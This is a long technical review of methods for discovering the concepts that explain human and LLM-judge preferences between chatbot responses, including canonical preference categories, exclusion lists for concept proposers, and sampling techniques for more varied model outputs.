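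The selection step helps with topics. Bravansky and colleagues used ten features to predict which of five classes each New York Times article belonged to. Accuracy was 73 percent with features chosen by reconstruction and 63 percent with features drawn at random from the clusters.

They took their preference data from two sources: 1,000 winning responses from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of chatbot responses ranked by people, and 1,000 from SHP, the set of Reddit replies. They selected 50 features from each, then dropped those that were too generic to use because their ratings hardly varied between responses. They trained models to predict preferences from ratings on the remaining features, and compared these with models based on 14 features that experts had written for an earlier study.

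| Features | Accuracy on HH-RLHF | Accuracy on SHP |
|---|---|---|
| 14 written by experts | 68.9% | 65.9% |
| First 5 discovered | 63.6% | 61.9% |
| First 14 discovered | 65.5% | 65.8% |
| First 50 discovered | 68.1% | 67.9% |

The experts' list is mostly generic, with items such as "is helpful for the original poster", "is factually correct" and "is easy to understand". Yet it did better than the same number of discovered features on HH-RLHF and equally well on SHP. With 50 features, the automatic method came within a point of the experts' list on HH-RLHF and scored two points higher on SHP.

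The features were at a disadvantage because the researchers chose them for describing winning responses, without comparing those responses with the losing ones. The experts could include a near-copy of the label. In a second test, each trained model picked the best of several generated responses, and GPT-4 Turbo compared that pick with a random one. More features did not help here either. On SHP, the pick won 65 percent of the time with 5 features and 55 percent with 50.

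### A canonical set of 21 preferences

These results suggest that a short generic list is hard to improve on. Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) argue in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* that a few categories capture most of what people want from a response, much as psychologists describe personality with a handful of traits such as the Big Five.

The researchers began with 33,000 Chatbot Arena conversations and kept the 18,319 that were in English, had a single turn and did not end in a tie. GPT-4o read each pair of responses, with the user's choice marked, and gave the most likely stylistic reasons for it. It gave each reason a short name, such as "conciseness", and a more detailed description, such as "single-line lambda function". This produced 4,469 different names. GPT-4o merged these into 230 categories, and the researchers kept the 21 that occurred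 in at least 1 percent of the data.

Clarity is the most common label, at 48 percent of pairs, followed by thoroughness (39 percent), accuracy (29 percent), conciseness and relevance (15 percent each) and engagement (11 percent). Most pairs have two labels. Helpfulness appears in under 2 percent, perhaps because the prompt asked for stylistic reasons. According to the paper's abstract, the 21 categories capture more than 89 percent of "preference variation across individuals".

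If that is right, there are good reasons to stop at 21 categories. A person can read the whole list, and each category has at least about 180 pairs, enough to compare models. The researchers ranked chatbots on each category separately and found that GPT-4, the best overall, came third for conciseness, behind GPT-3.5 Turbo and the much weaker Alpaca 13B. The categories also appear across very different topics, although their frequencies change. Humour, for example, is much more common in conversations about the arts than about computing. More specific concepts would need far more data to give comparable results, and many would be useless outside their own topic.

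### What the 89 percent measures

The 89 percent that Vodrahalli and colleagues report as "variation explained" measures coverage, or how much of the labeling falls into the 21 categories. In statistics, the term normally means how much of the differences in an outcome a model can predict, but they did not fit a model that predicts choices from the categories. Besides the abstract's version, one passage in the paper applies the figure to the original dataset and another to the 4,469 names. It can't apply to the names, because by the paper's own counts only 2,752 of them, or 62 percent, are in the 21 categories. It more likely refers to pairs or to uses of the names, since the common names were all kept.

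High coverage is easy to achieve with broad enough categories. A single category called "quality" would cover every pair but explain nothing, because it nearly restates the label. GPT-4o was also given the winning response before it named a reason, so it could write "thoroughness" when the longer response won and "conciseness" when the shorter one did. Both answers count towards coverage, and together they fit almost any result. Predicting a new choice would require knowing in advance which of the two the user cared about.

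Some of the breadth comes from the merging step, in which GPT-4o was prompted to group similar preferences and give each a name that "removes topic specifics". The breadth of the final list is therefore not evidence that people's preferences are themselves broad. "Clarity" includes 474 merged names, among them "Situational Awareness" and "Visual or Spatial Imagery", and "relevance" includes "Alignment with Game Themes". The Lisbon user's taste for off-route places might have ended up under "innovation", "diversity" or "customization", and a reader could not infer it from any of those names. The 1 percent cut-off then removed 209 of the 230 categories.

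The word "basis" also implies more than the researchers tested. The members of a mathematical basis are independent of one another, but the researchers report no measure of redundancy. "Thoroughness" and "informative" look similar, as do "relevance" and "context". The analysis pools everyone's choices, and the researchers leave modelling individual users to future work.

The researchers checked the reasons with people. Fifty raters each saw 20 pairs, learned which response most people had preferred, and ticked the reasons they thought applied. The options were the detailed description that GPT-4o had written for that pair, four descriptions taken from other pairs, and "other reason(s)". Raters ticked GPT-4o's own description more than 70 percent of the time and "other" only 8 percent. The researchers conclude that the 21 categories cover over 90 percent of real preferences. But raters chose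 among specific descriptions, not the 21 categories, and could tick several. They ticked descriptions from the same category more often than unrelated ones, so the categories carry some information. They ticked the description written for the pair more often still, which suggests that the category loses part of the reason.

A training experiment supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. The researchers trained two small models on the pairs in each category and had a judge score the results. Training on "concise" pairs cut the length of responses by about 60 percent, and training on "humor" and "engagement" also worked in both models. Clarity, thoroughness and accuracy, the three most common categories, did not improve significantly in either model, and clarity got worse in one. The models may already have been clear enough, and the researchers doubt that this kind of training can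 teach facts. Pairs labeled "clarity" may also have too little in common for a model to learn from.

The paper's evidence that the categories generalise comes from different topics within Chatbot Arena, so it cannot show whether they carry over to other datasets. The bias tests by Findeis and colleagues give better evidence, which partly supports the case for broad concepts. Annotators in both PRISM and Chatbot Arena leaned slightly towards longer responses and strongly against vague ones, with nearly identical figures, but they differed on neutrality. The principle of putting neutrality before information matched annotators' choices on 58 percent of the PRISM pairs it applied to and 41 percent of those in Chatbot Arena. A list limited to what the two datasets share would omit that difference. Later in 2025, Calderon and colleagues tested the separate question of how well shared concepts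 alone predict choices.

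## Excluding "helpfulness" and other common concepts, 2025

The 21 categories of Vodrahalli and colleagues are broad partly because the researchers merged thousands of narrower reasons. Categories can also be broad because the proposer never suggested narrow reasons. When Calderon and colleagues tested prompts for their study of preferences in eight domains, their proposer, Gemini 1.5 Pro, often suggested the same general concepts, such as "Helpfulness", for batch after batch of examples. The researchers responded by adding an exclusion list to the prompt, which tells the proposer not to repeat common concepts on the list.

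Calderon and colleagues also compared a model of preferences that used only concepts shared across domains with one that added domain-specific concepts. The comparison gives evidence on whether the domain-specific concepts improve predictions, but it can't show whether the exclusion list helped to find them. Their study first appeared in May 2025, and they published it that November at EMNLP, a conference on language processing.

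### Grouping similar questions

Five of the eight domains come from Reddit: general questions, travel, food, law, and book and film recommendations. A sixth consists of software questions from Stack Overflow. The other two are the existing preference datasets PKU, which concerns safety, and UltraFeedback, whose labels come from GPT-4. The researchers looked for concepts in each domain separately.

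A domain such as travel covers very different questions, so the researchers divided it further. They had Gemini read a tenth of the questions, five at a time, and list their subdomains and tasks. They kept up to ten of the most frequent labels of each kind and had Gemini apply these to every question. For travel, the subdomains include outdoor gear, camping and culture, and the tasks include seeking advice, sharing experiences and comparing products.

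To build each batch, the researchers drew a combination of subdomain and task, with common combinations more likely, and randomly picked five preference pairs that had both labels. Either label could be "None", which matched any question. So the pairs in some batches shared a subdomain and a task, those in others shared only one, and some batches were random samples of the domain.

Calderon and colleagues wanted the batches to discourage concepts that fit only one example and to bring out concepts that matter to a particular subject. These aims can conflict. Suppose the Lisbon pair is in a random batch with questions about tents, visas, airline seats and travelling with a baby. The five winning answers can have almost nothing in common except being clear or helpful. In a batch of five questions about city breaks, several winners might avoid the famous sights, and the proposer is more likely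 to identify this pattern. LLooM groups similar texts for much the same reason.

The labels are often too coarse to produce such a batch. One of the ten subdomains for travel is "Travel", and one for law is "Law". A batch labeled "Travel" and "Advice Seeking" could easily contain both the Lisbon question and the visa question.

Each domain had 300 batches, each containing five of its 400 pairs, so a pair appeared in nearly four batches on average. The proposer suggested ten concepts per batch, or 3,000 per domain and 24,000 in all, including repeats.

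The researchers also varied the question. Some prompts showed both responses and asked either why the user preferred the winner or why the loser was less favourable. Others showed a single response and asked why the user had chosen or rejected it, which may encourage generic answers because the proposer has nothing to compare it with.

### The ten excluded concepts

The researchers picked the concepts for the exclusion list by hand, after trying prompts on a few examples. The list contains Specificity, Clarity, Relevance, Helpfulness, Empathy, Accuracy, Informativeness, Creativity, Safety and Engagement.

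In half the batches, the prompt included the list with the instruction "Please, suggest concepts that are *completely different* from the following". In the other half, the proposer could name any concept. The prompt template also gives the batch's subdomain and task, followed by the instruction "Try to suggest domain-specific and task-specific concepts relevant to the provided examples."

Each excluded concept has a definition that explains what high and low scores mean. For example, a response scores high on "Specificity" if it gives detailed, precise information. This concept is generic because almost any answer could be more detailed.

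Calderon and colleagues don't explain why they used the list in only half the batches. A likely reason is that generic concepts help predict preferences, so a set without them would be less accurate. Restricting only half the prompts kept these concepts in the results while helping others appear.

A list made by hand is also a guess about which concepts are generic in the data. "Safety" is on the list but appears in the results as a domain-specific concept, meaning the proposer named it in fewer than four of the eight domains.

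### How repetition can hide a rare concept

To see what an exclusion list could achieve, suppose the proposer names a generic concept in 80 percent of a domain's 300 batches, giving it 240 mentions. A rate this high is plausible because clarity was among the reasons for 48 percent of pairs in the study by Vodrahalli and colleagues, and a proposer with ten answers for five pairs has more chances to mention it.

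Now suppose that a specific concept is visible in 2 percent of batches, and that the proposer names it 30 percent of the time when it is visible. The chance of a mention in any one batch is 0.02 × 0.3, or 0.006, so 300 batches produce an average of 1.8 mentions. The chance that the concept never comes up is

0.994³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.16

About one in six such concepts would never reach the merging step, let alone a test of whether they predict preferences.

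Exclusion could help by freeing space. If generic concepts normally take up five of the ten answers, banning them leaves ten answers for everything else instead of five. This might double the chance that the proposer names the specific concept when it is visible, from 30 to 60 percent. With the ban in half the batches, the chance of missing the concept falls to

0.994¹⁵⁰ × 0.988¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.07

The generic concept would still get about 120 mentions from the other batches. Banning it in every batch would lower the chance of missing the specific concept to about 3 percent, but the researchers would have to add the generic one back by hand.

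The doubling is only an assumption, and the concept in this example is rare. Each pair appears in nearly four batches, so a concept visible in six batches probably occurs in only one or two of the 400 pairs. The 400 pairs reserved for the regression would contain about as few examples, so the researchers could not have measured the concept's effect even if the proposer had found it.

For concepts common enough to test, the proposer's wording matters more than which examples are sampled. Movva and colleagues found off-the-beaten-path recommendations in 13 percent of the Community Alignment data. A property that common would appear in about half of random batches of five, or 150 out of 300, and a proposer that named it 30 percent of the time would mention it about 45 times. If such a concept is missing from the results, the proposer probably received many examples of it but described them in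 broader terms, or the concept was merged into a broader one. Because of how they are trained, language models tend to repeat their most likely answers, so more batches alone may not solve the problem.

### From 24,000 suggestions to 624 concepts

Merging duplicates left 624 concepts. The proposer had named 75 of them in at least four domains, and the researchers called these shared. The other 549 are domain-specific, although each can belong to up to three domains.

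Merging keeps the more common of two matching concepts, so it can remove a specific one. Suppose the travel batches had produced "Local Insight" twice and "Insightfulness" forty times. If the language model that checks for duplicates marked these as a match, only "Insightfulness" would remain.

The merging prompt offers some protection, because it tells the model to treat two concepts as duplicates only if every response would get the same score on both. A model that followed this rule would keep "Local Insight", since an answer about visas can be insightful without local knowledge. The researchers don't report how reliably the model applied the rule. After merging, they had the model write a definition of each remaining concept from up to five of the proposer's descriptions, which may also remove details peculiar to one batch.

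For each domain, the table gives the number of domain-specific concepts and three that had especially large weights for people, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash or the reward model QRM.

| Domain | Domain-specific concepts | Three with large weights |
|---|---|---|
| General questions | 142 | Constructiveness, Direct Answer, Fluency |
| Software | 65 | Actionable Advice, Self-Containment, Updated Information |
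| Law | 58 | Alternative Solutions, Avoiding Self-Promotion, Avoiding Speculation |
| Food | 65 | Addressing Constraints, Problem Diagnosis, Recipe Modification |
| Travel | 124 | Encouragement, Perspective, Value Addition |
| Books and films | 72 | Diversity, Evidence, Scope Management |
| UltraFeedback | 151 | Format Adherence, Plausibility, Requirement Fulfillment |
| PKU | 77 | Risk Mitigation, Safety, Subtlety |

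Some of these concepts are fairly narrow. "Recipe Modification" makes sense only for cooking, and a reader can easily check whether a legal answer promotes its author's services. But "Fluency" could apply to any answer, and "Value Addition" is as vague as "Helpfulness". The proposer found 124 domain-specific concepts for travel, yet none of the three in the table concerns places, prices or seasons. The ten most prominent travel concepts for Reddit voters, which include "Emotional Impact" and "Immediacy", have the same problem.

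A vague concept with an unusual name can therefore count as domain-specific, but a narrow concept can't if the proposer names it in many domains.

### Shared and domain-specific weights

Before scoring a pair, Gemini selected the concepts relevant to it from the shared ones and those specific to its domain. Every other concept got a score of 0, so "Recipe Modification" never affects a prediction about Lisbon. The researchers then fitted a regression in which the weights for domain d have two parts:

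β(d) = b + s(d)

The weights b are the same in every domain, and s(d) contains the adjustments for domain d. A shared concept can have both a general weight and an adjustment, but the researchers set a domain-specific concept's entry in b to zero, so it has only its entry in s(d).

In the Lisbon pair, A leads B by 1 point on helpfulness and 5 points on off-route places. Suppose helpfulness has a shared weight of 0.10 and an adjustment of −0.04 for travel, while off-route places has no shared weight and a travel weight of 0.12. The weighted sum is 0.06 × 1 + 0.12 × 5 = 0.66, which gives A a 66 percent chance of winning. With the shared weights alone, the sum is 0.10 and the chance is 52 percent.

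To fit both sets of weights at once, Calderon and colleagues minimised

Σ_d [ Σᵢ ℓ(yᵢ, (b + s(d))·xᵢ) + α Σᵢ ℓ(yᵢ, b·xᵢ) ] + λ_b‖b‖₁ + λ_s Σ_d ‖s(d)‖₁

Here xᵢ contains the concept scores for pair i, yᵢ is 1 if the first response won and −1 if the second did, and ℓ(y, z) = ln(1 + e^(−yz)) is the logistic regression loss, which is large when a confident prediction is wrong. The first sum measures the errors of the full weights in each domain. The second measures the errors of the shared weights on their own, so that they can make predictions in a new domain. It counts for one eighth as much because α is 1 divided by the number of domains. The last two terms penalise large weights, which makes many of them exactly zero (‖b‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights in b).

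The number of specific concepts that seem to matter depends heavily on these penalties. At one setting for human preferences, the regression used 18 shared weights and an average of 27 domain-specific weights per domain, including adjustments to shared concepts. Doubling λ_s cut that average to 7. The researchers report that domain-specific concepts rank highest in most of their explanations, but they chose the penalties for those explanations to emphasise domain-specific effects. They also report that the leading concepts were roughly the same at other settings.

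The explanations give each concept's importance as a lift, which is the relative increase in a response's predicted chance of winning when its score on that concept rises by one. The lift is approximately 50 × (b + s(d)) percent. The invented travel weight of 0.12 gives a lift of 6 percent, which would raise a 50 percent chance to 53 percent.

### What specific concepts add to predictions

The next table compares the full regression with one that uses only the 75 shared concepts, each with the same weight in every domain. The accuracies use scores from comparing the two responses directly. The last column gives the corresponding gain when Gemini instead rated each response separately from 1 to 7.

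| Domain | Shared concepts only | Full model | Gain, direct comparison (points) | Gain, separate ratings (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 63.8% | 63.9% | +0.1 | −0.7 |
| Software | 65.0% | 70.8% | +5.8 | −0.8 |
| Law | 62.6% | 62.3% | −0.3 | +3.8 |
| Food | 56.2% | 61.2% | +5.0 | +4.2 |
| Travel | 63.7% | 66.1% | +2.4 | +3.0 |
| Books and films | 60.7% | 67.1% | +6.4 | 0.0 |
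| UltraFeedback | 67.1% | 71.6% | +4.5 | +4.4 |
| PKU | 59.3% | 61.0% | +1.7 | +3.1 |
| Average | 62.3% | 65.5% | +3.2 | +2.1 |

An average gain of two or three points is substantial when the shared concepts are only about 12 points better than chance. With separate ratings, the full model reached 66.0 percent. (The paper's text swaps the full model's two figures, but they are consistent across its tables.) The best judge tested, a majority vote of eight Gemini 1.5 Flash prompts with ten examples each, also reached 66.0 percent, and GPT-4o reached 64.0 percent. The method thus only matched the strongest baseline, though with weights that a reader can inspect, while the abstract describes it as outperforming the baselines.

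The gains in individual domains are much less certain. Software gained 5.8 points under one scoring method and lost 0.8 under the other. Results for law and for book and film recommendations were also inconsistent. Food, travel, UltraFeedback and PKU gained under both methods. But the labels in UltraFeedback come from GPT-4, so its gain isn't evidence about people, though the researchers include it in their average for human preferences.

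The comparison also changes two things at once, because the full model adds domain-specific concepts and lets the weights of shared concepts vary between domains. Some of the gain could come from learning, for example, that confidence matters more in legal answers than in recipes. Separating these effects would require a model that uses only the 75 shared concepts but lets their weights vary by domain, and Calderon and colleagues don't report one.

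Specific concepts helped much less in predicting the choices of language models. For the nine judges, some of which were the same model with different prompts, the full regression averaged 81.8 percent with direct comparison, and the shared concepts alone averaged 81.3 percent. The difference for each of the two reward models was 0.3 points. Judges may apply much the same broad criteria in every domain, which would leave little for domain-specific concepts to explain.

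The researchers also trained the regressions on seven domains and tested them on the eighth. The full model predicted human preferences with 62.9 percent accuracy, compared with 62.3 percent for the model with only shared concepts. This gap is weak evidence about the value of domain-specific concepts, because the full model also uses only its shared weights in a new domain. At most, it suggests that allowing for differences between domains during training produces slightly better shared weights. Concepts specific to one domain might still be useful in another. For example, "Avoiding Speculation", which had a large weight in law, could well matter for medical questions, but this test doesn't use its law-specific weight.

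### Steering responses and breaking ties

The researchers tested whether concepts could be used to influence judges, because prediction alone can't show that a judge responds to a concept. They took 50 new questions from each domain and had GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash answer them with and without concepts in the prompt. Some prompts included the four concepts with the largest weights for the judge in that domain, and others included four domain-specific concepts drawn at random. The judge then compared each answer written with concepts to the one written without them. The table shows how often the answers written with concepts won, counting ties as half a win.

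| Judge | Model writing the answers | Four concepts with the largest weights | Four random concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4o-mini | 86% | 65% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 63% | 44% |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | 69% | 59% |
| GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 57% | 46% |
| QRM (a reward model) | GPT-4o-mini | 55% | 44% |
| QRM (a reward model) | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 50% | 36% |

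The heavily weighted concepts did better than the random ones every time, by 10 to 21 points. The weights therefore identify properties that affect these judges' choices, although the answers Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote for QRM were no better than plain ones. No people judged the answers.

This is weak evidence for specific concepts, because the judges' largest weights are mostly on broad ones. In the explanation of GPT-4o's choices about travel, the four most prominent concepts are "Helpfulness", "Value Addition", "Informativeness" and "Positive Framing". The test therefore mostly compared broad concepts that the judge weights heavily with specific ones that might not suit the question. Comparing the most heavily weighted shared concepts with the most heavily weighted specific ones would have been more informative.

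The other test concerned ties, cases where a judge changes its verdict when the two responses swap places. Calderon and colleagues broke each tie by prompting a model to choose the response that better fitted four given concepts. They used five sets of ties and two tie-breaking models. The averages below are gains in agreement with people on the tied pairs, compared with leaving the ties unresolved.

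| Concepts in the prompt | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|
| None; the model simply picks the better response | 3.1 |
| Four random concepts | 3.2 |
| Four with the largest weights for the judge | 4.1 |
| Four with the largest weights for people | 5.0 |
| Four with the largest difference, people's weight minus the judge's | 6.7 |

Choosing concepts by the difference between their weights for people and for the judge worked best on average. This method removes concepts with equal weights and penalizes those, like "Helpfulness", that have more weight for the judge. It resembles an exclusion list based on measured weights instead of a researcher's guess. But the practical benefit is small. About 21 percent of pairs were ties for Gemini 1.5 Flash with a basic prompt, so a gain of 5.2 points on those pairs adds only about one point to its overall accuracy.

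### Whether the exclusion list worked

None of these tests measures the effect of the exclusion list. The researchers began an ablation study that would have rerun the discovery stage without some of its parts, but they did not complete it because scoring the concepts was too expensive. They also don't report how many of the 624 concepts came only from batches with the list, or how often the proposer named excluded concepts anyway, though neither count would require new scores.

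One preliminary result suggests that the proposer had a more basic problem. When the researchers replaced the human labels with Gemini 1.5 Flash's choices, the vast majority of the discovered concepts stayed the same. They suggest that the two sets of labels often agree and that the proposer may make little use of them. Agreement can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini 1.5 Flash matched the human labels only about 65 percent of the time in the main tests, counting ties as half. At that rate, roughly nine in ten batches of five would have at least one changed label.

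A proposer that ignores the labels can still be useful. "Recommends places off the usual tourist route" describes a difference between two answers regardless of which one people preferred, and the regression can be used to test whether people like it. But such a proposer has no basis for favoring concepts that affect choices over concepts that merely sound relevant, and a model can produce plausible-sounding concepts without seeing any data.

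"Helpfulness" is still among the ten shared concepts with the largest weights for all nine judges and both reward models, and so is "Usefulness". Half the prompts allowed "Helpfulness", so its presence doesn't mean the list failed. But the method reduces the space generic concepts take up in the prompts without reducing their influence on the final explanations.

Another weakness is that banning a concept by name doesn't exclude its synonyms, as "usefulness" shows. The next table lists six of the ten excluded concepts beside similar ones from the published explanations.

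| Excluded concept | Similar concepts in the results |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Usefulness, Practical Advice |
| Specificity | Concreteness, Tangibility |
| Relevance | Topicality, Focus |
| Accuracy | Factuality, Correctness |
| Informativeness | Comprehensiveness, Completeness |
| Safety | Risk Mitigation, Harmful Advice |

The proposer could have suggested any of these concepts in the unrestricted batches, so the list may not have caused them. But they are what one would expect from a model that avoids the forbidden words and otherwise changes little. The instruction to suggest "completely different" concepts should have ruled them out. Earlier studies had similar problems. GPT-4 produced redundant concepts for Ludan and colleagues even when its prompt included the existing ones, and the proposer in Inverse Constitutional AI wrote a generic rule despite being told to avoid such rules.

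Later experiments suggest why such instructions sometimes fail. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) tested a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 2,500 prompts with one-word answers, telling it not to use the expected word. The model used the forbidden word in 5 percent of samples when the word's probability without the ban was below 20 percent, and in 44 percent when that probability was 80 percent or more. In about a quarter of the failures, the ban had made the word more likely.

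Concepts go on an exclusion list because the proposer names them so readily, and a ban may be least reliable for exactly those concepts. The 44 percent figure shouldn't carry over directly, because a question about the capital of France has one right answer, while a proposer can choose from many reasonable concepts.

*The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) describes an effect closer to the problem of synonyms. Telling a model to avoid a concept eliminated explicit mentions of it. With one form of the instruction, however, the outputs were still closer in meaning to the forbidden concept than outputs from prompts that never mentioned it, by a small margin of 0.19 standard deviations. The study did not involve preference data.

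A list of themes that changes during the search might handle synonyms better than ten fixed names. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) uses such a list when comparing a model's outputs before and after a change such as fine-tuning. Once the proposer has produced ten hypotheses, the system groups them into up to five clusters by their embeddings and takes the hypothesis nearest the centre of each. A language model summarises the themes of these hypotheses, and the system then prompts the proposer to look for differences outside those themes. The system updates the summary at regular intervals. When the proposer returns to a group of texts it has already described, the system also adds the proposer's earlier hypotheses about them to the prompt and requests a different angle.

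If "Helpfulness" and "Usefulness" both came up early, the summary could exclude practical value as a theme, which would also rule out "Practical Advice". Pope and colleagues included the instruction as an option in their system to widen coverage and reduce redundancy. However, it may exclude an important theme simply because the proposer found it first.

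## Sampling for more varied proposals, 2024 to 2026

An exclusion list can block only concepts that a person or an earlier round of the search has already named. Researchers can also change how they sample from the proposer so that its most likely answers appear less often. They have tested several such methods, mostly on jokes, stories and simple questions with many right answers. Work on grading criteria has relied more on choosing varied items from a large pool of proposals.

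### Why extra calls add so little

If a model gives answer i with probability pᵢ, then N separate calls produce, on average,

Σᵢ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᴺ]

different answers. Suppose a proposer could name 100 concepts. If all were equally likely, 100 calls would produce about 63 of them. If ten generic concepts had a 9 percent chance each and the other 90 shared the remaining 10 percent, 100 calls would produce about 19, including all ten generic ones. Even 1,000 calls would miss about 30.

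Real models can be more repetitive than this. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), researchers had a model generate 4,000 ideas on each topic. They counted an idea as a duplicate if its embedding had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any earlier idea's (1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction). Only 200 of the 4,000 were not duplicates, and the share of new ideas kept falling from batch to batch. In *SimpleStrat*, a model asked to play rock paper scissors chose rock 99 times out of 100.

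Concept proposers have an advantage in producing varied proposals because each call can include different examples. Even so, nearly all the suggestions in Calderon and colleagues' study were duplicates.

### How preference training narrows the output

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace part of the repetition to the people who label preference data. People tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process, so a rater who sees two equally good responses may favour the more predictable one. Training on such choices makes predictable answers more likely still. Under the researchers' assumptions, the trained model gives answer y to prompt x with a probability proportional to

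π(y | x)^γ × exp(r(x, y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

Here π is the answer's probability under the base model, which has only learned to predict text, and r is the answer's real quality. The number α measures how much raters favour predictable text, and β measures how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point. When α is positive, γ is greater than 1, which widens the gap between likely and unlikely answers. For example, if the base model is ten times as likely to name "helpfulness" as "off-route places", and the two answers are equally good, then with a γ of 2 the trained model's ratio is 100 to 1.

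To estimate α, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of responses with equal correctness ratings and checked whether raters found the more predictable response more helpful. They did, and α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. But equally correct responses can still differ in quality. A clearly written answer may be both more predictable and more useful, so the estimate could partly reflect real quality.

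Preference data can't fully explain the loss of variety either. Zhang and colleagues measured the variety of poems from successive versions of one model, Tulu 3, on a scale where 100 percent is the maximum. The base model scored 45.4 percent. The score fell to 20.8 percent after the model was trained to imitate example answers, and to 10.8 percent after preference training. Most of the loss came from the imitation stage, which uses no preference pairs.

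### Different words, same concept

For the Lisbon pair, a proposer could return these five phrases:

- recommends places off the usual tourist route
- suggests hidden gems
- points to lesser-known sights
- goes beyond the standard itinerary
- picks spots that most visitors miss

Two descriptions can name the same concept with hardly any words in common, and two that differ by a single word, such as "recommends quiet places" and "recommends cheap places", can name different concepts.

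The five phrases would score as highly varied on a measure of shared wording, such as ROUGE-L. Measures based on embeddings handle paraphrases better, and the two kinds can give different results. When Zhang and colleagues changed the prompt for GPT-4.1's poems, variety measured by embeddings rose from 10.6 to 15.2 percent, while ROUGE-L stayed almost the same.

A third approach is to count distinct meanings. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) built *NoveltyBench*, which uses a classifier to sort a model's answers into groups with equivalent content, then counts the groups. They trained the classifier on 1,000 pairs of answers they had labeled themselves, according to *Creative Preference Optimization* (2025). *NoveltyBench* found that 20 leading models gave less varied answers than human writers, and that larger models were often less varied than smaller ones in the same family.

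Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, point out another problem with embeddings, which is that answers to the same prompt naturally resemble each other more than answers to unrelated prompts do. They found that this explained much, but not all, of the similarity an earlier study had reported. Any two concepts from travel data will likewise both be short phrases about travel advice, so a fixed cut-off such as 0.8 could merge concepts that are different. Such a cut-off may also have overstated the repetition among the 4,000 research ideas.

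None of these measures captures specificity. "Clarity", "accuracy", "warmth" and "brevity" would score well on variety because they have quite different meanings, but all four are generic.

### Raising the temperature

Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each word. A temperature of T changes every probability p to p^(1/T), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Temperatures above 1 therefore make unlikely words more probable.

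Raising the temperature adds little variety when one answer dominates. In the rock paper scissors example, suppose a single word settles the choice, with a 99 percent chance of rock and 0.5 percent each for paper and scissors. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.4 would still produce rock about 96 times out of 100. Much higher temperatures would even out the choice, but they would also make odd or wrong words more likely throughout a longer answer.

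Zhang and colleagues tried six temperatures between 0.4 and 1.4 on poems from two models. At every temperature, changing the prompt balanced variety and quality better than sampling single poems, and it could be combined with changing the temperature. *SimpleStrat* divides the possible answers into groups and samples from each. On questions with many correct answers, it covered up to five times as many of them. In creative writing, its outputs were about as varied at temperature 0 as at temperature 1.

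### Lists, earlier answers and stated probabilities

A model that writes several answers in one call can take the earlier ones into account, so it is less likely to repeat itself. Zhang and colleagues compared four prompts, collecting 30 answers to each of 100 requests per task. The table averages their results over ten models for jokes and nine for poems and stories. Variety is 100 percent minus the average similarity between embeddings, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored the quality.

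| Prompt | Jokes: variety | Jokes: quality | Poems: variety | Poems: quality | Stories: variety | Stories: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer per call | 30.0% | 84.0 | 11.4% | 61.9 | 22.3% | 59.7 |
| Five answers per call | 57.5% | 83.9 | 18.3% | 61.2 | 29.6% | 56.9 |
| One at a time, with earlier answers shown | 57.6% | 84.2 | 14.9% | 63.0 | 26.0% | 60.3 |
| Five per call, with probabilities | 62.5% | 82.8 | 21.9% | 61.0 | 34.7% | 56.5 |

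Showing the model its earlier answers and asking for another works like an exclusion list that grows with each answer. This nearly doubled the variety of jokes without lowering quality on any of the three tasks, but it increased the variety of poems and stories less than plain lists did. It is also slower, because each call must wait for the previous one to finish and the prompt grows each time.

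Lists can be much longer than five. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected 50 answers to each of a set of real user requests. When they picked a model at random for each request, they got an average of 13.7 distinct answers by asking for one answer at a time, 18.3 by asking for two, and 27.8 by asking for every possible answer. Average quality, on a scale of 1 to 10, fell from 4.9 to 4.5 and then 3.7. Quality also fell as a list went on. On another set of questions, answers in long lists were about two thirds shorter than single answers. A concept proposer can tolerate weak candidates better than a chatbot, because later steps test each concept and drop those that predict nothing.

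Very long searches may also need new material. *Inducing Sustained Creativity and Diversity in Large Language Models* warns that methods designed to vary a small set of answers soon produce repeats. *Nova* (2024) had a model plan a new literature search before each round of research ideas, and this produced 3.4 times as many unique novel ideas as the same system without the planning. For preference data, the equivalent would be to show the proposer different pairs.

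Verbalized Sampling, the method in the table's last row, asks the model for five answers and a probability for each. Zhang and colleagues reason that the most likely reply to "tell me a joke" is a typical joke, while the most likely reply to a request for a distribution of jokes is a varied set. The prompt can also restrict answers to those with a stated probability below a limit such as 0.10, and lower limits produced more varied answers. This could help in a search for rare concepts, although an improbable concept may just be strange.

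In the table, adding probabilities to a list of five increased variety by 4 to 5 points. Human raters also found the responses with probabilities more varied, but for jokes, most of the increase over single answers came from using a list. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), raters gave pairs of jokes 1.83 for single answers, 2.93 for lists and 3.01 for lists with probabilities. For poems, the scores were 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39.

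Liu and colleagues could not reproduce the advantage over lists. Their measure, diversity coverage, adds up the quality scores of the distinct answers and divides by the highest possible total. With 50 answers per question, GPT-4o scored 11.0 percent using their plain list prompt, 8.7 percent when that prompt also asked for probabilities, and 7.3 percent using Zhang and colleagues' original prompt. The smaller Llama 8B scored 10.0, 9.2 and 9.1 percent with the same three prompts. The two studies used different measures and list lengths, and a model already listing everything it can may gain little from stating probabilities.

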